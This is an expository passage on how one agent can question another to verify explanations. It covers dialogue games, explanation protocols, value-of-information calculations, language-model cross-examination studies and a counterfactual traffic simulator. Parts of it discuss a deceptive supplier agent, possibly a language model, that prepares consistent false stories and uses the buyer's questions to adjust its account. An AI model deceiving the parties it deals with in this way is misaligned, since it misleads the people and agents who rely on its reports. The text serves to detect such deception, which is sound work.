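The supplier's log contains no such notice, so they have found where they differ. The conversation stops here because the program can't explain information that came from outside it. If the belief had come from an earlier plan, they could have discussed that plan next.

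A party asked "why didn't you do this?" may also ask why the other expected it, and the two then swap roles. Neither party may repeat a move, and the conversation ends when no legal reply is left. Each party then compares its log with what the other asserted. The two may disagree about a belief, a plan or its priority, the information received, or the action itself. If they have several disagreements, they can hold the conversation again.

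Dennis and Oren prove that neither party ends up with false beliefs about the other's log. The proof relies on a rule that a party may assert only what its own log contains, so it doesn't cover a supplier that lies. They also leave open how the parties should revise their beliefs afterwards. In the example, the buyer still has to find out whether the notice arrived.

A dialogue game is an exchange with fixed rules about who may give which replies. Researchers have written dialogue games for purchase negotiations and mediation, and *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) presents one for recommendations.

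Davies and Esfandiari object in *Ex-Plan* that the asker may need a long chain of questions to reach the decisive event. Their method uses the log to answer a single question of the form "why this instead of that?" In their example, a household robot orders beer online instead of taking one from the fridge. The method finds the plan behind the order, then the most similar plan that would have produced the alternative. It lists the conditions that only the second plan required, here beer in the fridge. It then searches the log backwards for the last event that made this condition false, which was the robot noticing that the fridge was empty.

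This method would work well for the buyer if the buyer had an accurate log. Shipping the parts requires both an open port and parts in stock. If the supplier had diverted the parts, the method would therefore return both the port closure and the sale to another customer. But it only compares conditions at one decision, so it can miss alternatives that an earlier choice had ruled out.

### Accept, reject or ask for more

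In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, the parties try to find where they disagree, but a buyer usually also has to make a decision. *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations* (Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues, 2023) supports such decisions with 13 message types, designed for agents that make recommendations.

Suppose the supplier recommends forwarder A. The buyer has four kinds of reply:

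- It can accept the recommendation.
- It can reject it, either for a reason that applies only this time or because it conflicts with a lasting preference. The supplier then makes another recommendation.
- It can ask why. If the explanation is unclear, it can ask for more detail as often as it likes.
- It can ask why the supplier didn't recommend forwarder B. The supplier either compares the two or explains why B is unsuitable, and the buyer then accepts A or insists on B.

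Asking for more detail can change the kind of answer as well as its length. In Ciatto and colleagues' example, an agent recommends an Asian restaurant because it is nearby, it is well rated, and the user likes sushi. When the user asks for more detail, the agent gives its general rule, which is to pick the highest-rated restaurant within a kilometre that suits the user's tastes. A general rule is much more useful to a suspicious receiver, who can check it against other cases. If the supplier claims that it always recommends the fastest forwarder, the buyer can compare that claim with the supplier's earlier recommendations.

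The protocol specifies when the receiver may accept an explanation, but not when it should. In the accompanying software, the developer has to supply the component that evaluates explanations.

### What an answer is worth

The buyer can calculate in advance whether a question is worth asking. After considering the supplier's motives for blaming the port, it assigned a probability of 43 per cent to the supplier being blocked, 7 per cent to it being careless and 50 per cent to it diverting. Suppose that by keeping the contract, the buyer gains 10 if the supplier is blocked, loses 2 if it is careless and loses 10 if it is diverting, while by leaving, the buyer neither gains nor loses anything. Keeping the contract is then worth about −0.9 on average, so without further information the buyer should leave.

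The buyer now asks for the port's notice that this particular consignment was held there, which it can check with the port. A blocked supplier produces a valid notice with probability 0.9, since paperwork sometimes goes missing. The other two do so with probability 0.1, perhaps because the parts reached the port late and were then held too. The table shows the rounded results.

| What happens | Probability | Blocked | Careless | Diverting | Value of keeping the contract |
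|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid notice | 44% | 87% | 2% | 11% | 7.5 |
| No notice | 56% | 8% | 12% | 81% | −7.5 |

The buyer keeps the contract if it gets the notice and leaves if it doesn't. Its expected gain is 0.44 × 7.5, or about 3.3, compared with 0 if it leaves without asking, so it should ask if the question costs less than 3.3. Knowing the cause for certain would be worth 4.3, so the notice provides more than three quarters of that value.

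If all three kinds of supplier were equally likely to produce the document, asking for it would not help the agent work out which kind it is dealing with. A general announcement that the port had closed has this problem, even though it is easy to check.

A question can also be informative without changing the buyer's decision. Suppose a blocked supplier gives a satisfactory answer with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.8. A satisfactory answer raises the probability of a blocked supplier from 43 to 46 per cent, but the buyer should still leave. Knowing for certain whether the supplier was careless wouldn't change this decision either, because the buyer should leave in both cases. It would help a buyer that had decided to stay and was choosing a remedy.

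### One language model cross-examines another

These probabilities are invented. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) measured how often questions exposed false claims by real language models. An examinee model makes a factual claim, and an examiner model asks it questions and can follow up on the answers, for at most five turns. The examiner then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles, with different instructions for each.

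In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejects the original claim. The method relies on a false claim being likely to conflict with the examinee's other answers.

The table gives results for GPT-3 in both roles. The ranges cover four sets of factual questions, each with 1,000 examples.

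| Method | False claims caught | Rejected claims that really were false |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "are you sure?" | 18–23% | 75–80% |
| Cross-examine once | 65–70% | 71–82% |
| Cross-examine three times and take a vote | 71–78% | 79–83% |
| Cross-examine without follow-up questions | 65–71% | 67–79% |

Specific questions caught about three times as many false claims as asking the model whether it was sure. The benefit of follow-up questions is less clear. Cohen and colleagues report a large drop in performance without them, but the comparison is with a vote of three cross-examinations. Compared with a single cross-examination, leaving out the follow-ups lowered the F1 score by one point or less on three of the four question sets and by about four on the other. If the version without follow-ups ran only once, most of the benefit credited to follow-ups comes from repeating the examination.

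On the set where GPT-3 was wrong about half the time, the vote caught 77 per cent of false claims, but the published figures imply that it also rejected about 20 per cent of true ones. If cross-examination distinguished blocked suppliers from the others at the same rates, it would be worth about 2.2 to the buyer, less than the port's notice is worth.

That is probably too optimistic for a supplier with something to hide. GPT-3 was mistaken, but it had no reason to defend its claim. Cohen and colleagues also had the models deliberately produce false claims, and the examiners rejected between 76 and 99 per cent of these when they took a vote. But the examinee was told only to answer questions about its claim and had no instruction to defend it. Some of the claims were also absurd, such as one that placed Fontenay in Antarctica.

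The examiner's failures are more relevant to the buyer. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80 per cent of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. They suggest that the examinee's false beliefs were consistent with each other, so the examiner found no contradiction. A supplier with a well-prepared story would deliberately produce the same pattern.

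The models are also several generations old. Newer models may ask better questions as examiners and tell more consistent stories as examinees, so the old rates don't show which side would now have the advantage. A more relevant test would reward the examinee for defending a false account, give it time to prepare, and compare questions about the account with requests for records the examiner can check.

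### "What if" questions to a simulator

An agent that doubts another's answers can put its questions to a model of the environment instead. AXIS, a system from Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, does this for self-driving cars. A language model receives a question about a car's behaviour and investigates it with four commands to a traffic simulator:

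- "Add" puts another vehicle on the road.
- "Remove" takes a vehicle away.
- "What if" makes a vehicle do something else from a given moment.
- "What" asks what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

Suppose car 0 moves into the left lane just after car 1 cuts in front of it. The language model removes car 1 and reruns the scene, and car 0 stays in its lane. When the model instead forces car 0 to stay behind car 1, car 0's safety and efficiency get worse. The model concludes that car 0 changed lanes because car 1 was in its way.

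This follows a psychological theory that people choosing among causes favour one that occurs with the outcome across many similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drink instead of the tree, because without the tree the driver would probably have hit something else.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten traffic scenes, with up to three questions about each scene. They compared AXIS, which lets a model use a simulator, with the same model explaining the scene without one. Claude 3.5, in place of human judges, scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's, and used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action.

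| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS because AXIS writes a new explanation after each round of questions, and the table uses the round that the judge scored highest for correctness and general quality. The model without a simulator had only one attempt. The prediction accuracies have standard errors of about 10 percentage points. With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted the goal 56 per cent of the time and the next action 53 per cent, so several of the explanations made its predictions worse.

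AXIS did poorly in two kinds of scene that matter to a receiving agent. When another driver behaved irrationally, the language models mostly ignored the behavior and never tried a "what if" where someone broke the rules. They also struggled with hidden vehicles. In one scene, a car with priority stops for no visible reason, and the car the question is about infers that another vehicle must be approaching from behind a building. Car B has to make the same kind of inference when Car A brakes and a van blocks the view.

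A simulator has no motive to mislead, but its results depend on what its designer assumed. To simulate what the supplier would have done if no other customer had wanted the parts, the buyer must first assume how much the supplier cares about money. A simulator is more useful for physical questions, such as whether parts that left the warehouse on the promised date would have reached the port before it closed.

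### When to stop

The dialogues and experiments use different stopping rules. Dennis and Oren's parties stop when they run out of legal moves, and Ciatto and colleagues leave the decision to the receiver. Cohen's examiner stops when it has no more questions or reaches the limit of five turns. AXIS allows ten rounds, but every model except Llama usually signalled that it was finished before then, and the average was about five rounds.

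Models may not reliably judge when they have asked enough questions. Gyevnár and colleagues observed that models sometimes proposed an answer too early. Asking more questions could also hurt performance. In its seventh round, Llama tended to ask about something unrelated, such as removing a vehicle it had never considered, and then based its whole explanation on the reply. Its scores dropped in that round and mostly recovered in the next.

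The buyer can instead stop when the next question would cost more than it is worth. Suppose the buyer could ask for a second document, as informative as the port's notice and independent of it. If the notice was valid, the second document is worth only 0.17, because the buyer already expects to keep the contract and would rarely change its mind. If there was no notice, the second document is worth nothing by itself, because the buyer would do better to leave even if that document were valid.

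However, this rule can make the buyer stop too soon, because it counts only the value of the next question. After a missing notice, it would take two more valid documents to make the buyer stay. The chance of getting both is about 7 per cent, which makes the pair worth 0.54 before costs. If each request costs 0.1, the buyer should keep asking, even though the next document has no value on its own.

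### Rehearsed answers

A supplier that knows which documents the buyer will request can prepare them. The table shows how the value of asking for the port's notice falls as a diverting supplier becomes more likely to produce one that passes the buyer's check.

| Chance that a diverting supplier's notice passes | Value of the question |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 0.3 |
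| 77% or more | 0 |

At the bottom of the table, the buyer should leave even if it sees a notice, so it has no reason to ask. Varying the questions helps if the supplier has to prepare its evidence in advance. It helps less if the supplier is a language model, which can make up new details as fast as the buyer asks for them. Examiners in Cohen's experiment often asked the same thing twice in different words, but a supplier that keeps its earlier answers in its context can easily repeat them.

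Questions about details are still useful, because the forwarder can contradict a supplier's answer such as "your parts reached the port on Friday". The forwarder's answer is most useful if the forwarder hasn't heard the supplier's version. Two agents provide little more evidence than one if they have agreed on a story, or if they run on the same model and fill gaps with the same guesses.

### What a question gives away

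In Dennis and Oren's system, a "why" question commits the asker to nothing and doesn't change the other party's picture of the asker. Winikoff, by contrast, argues that someone who asks about a particular action indicates that it was the first one they didn't expect. An honest supplier can use this to skip whatever the buyer already accepts, which is partly why his agent's answers are so short.

A diverting supplier can use what a question reveals to adjust its story. If the buyer asks, "Why were you offering our parts on another market?", the supplier learns that the buyer has seen the offer, and may reply that a program posted it automatically. The buyer does better to ask first where the parts were on the day of the offer, without mentioning the offer. If the supplier says they were already at the port, it has committed to that claim before it knows what evidence the buyer can check it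 against.

A rejection can also reveal the receiver's preferences. Ciatto and colleagues intend the explainer to store these preferences and use them to make better recommendations, which helps when both agents want the same thing. But a buyer that turns down forwarder B because it can't wait more than five days has also told the supplier how urgent the order is, and the supplier may raise its price.

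The buyer can avoid this by asking some of its questions elsewhere. A simulator won't pass on what the buyer asked, and the harbour authority has no obvious reason to. The forwarder might, since it also works for the supplier.
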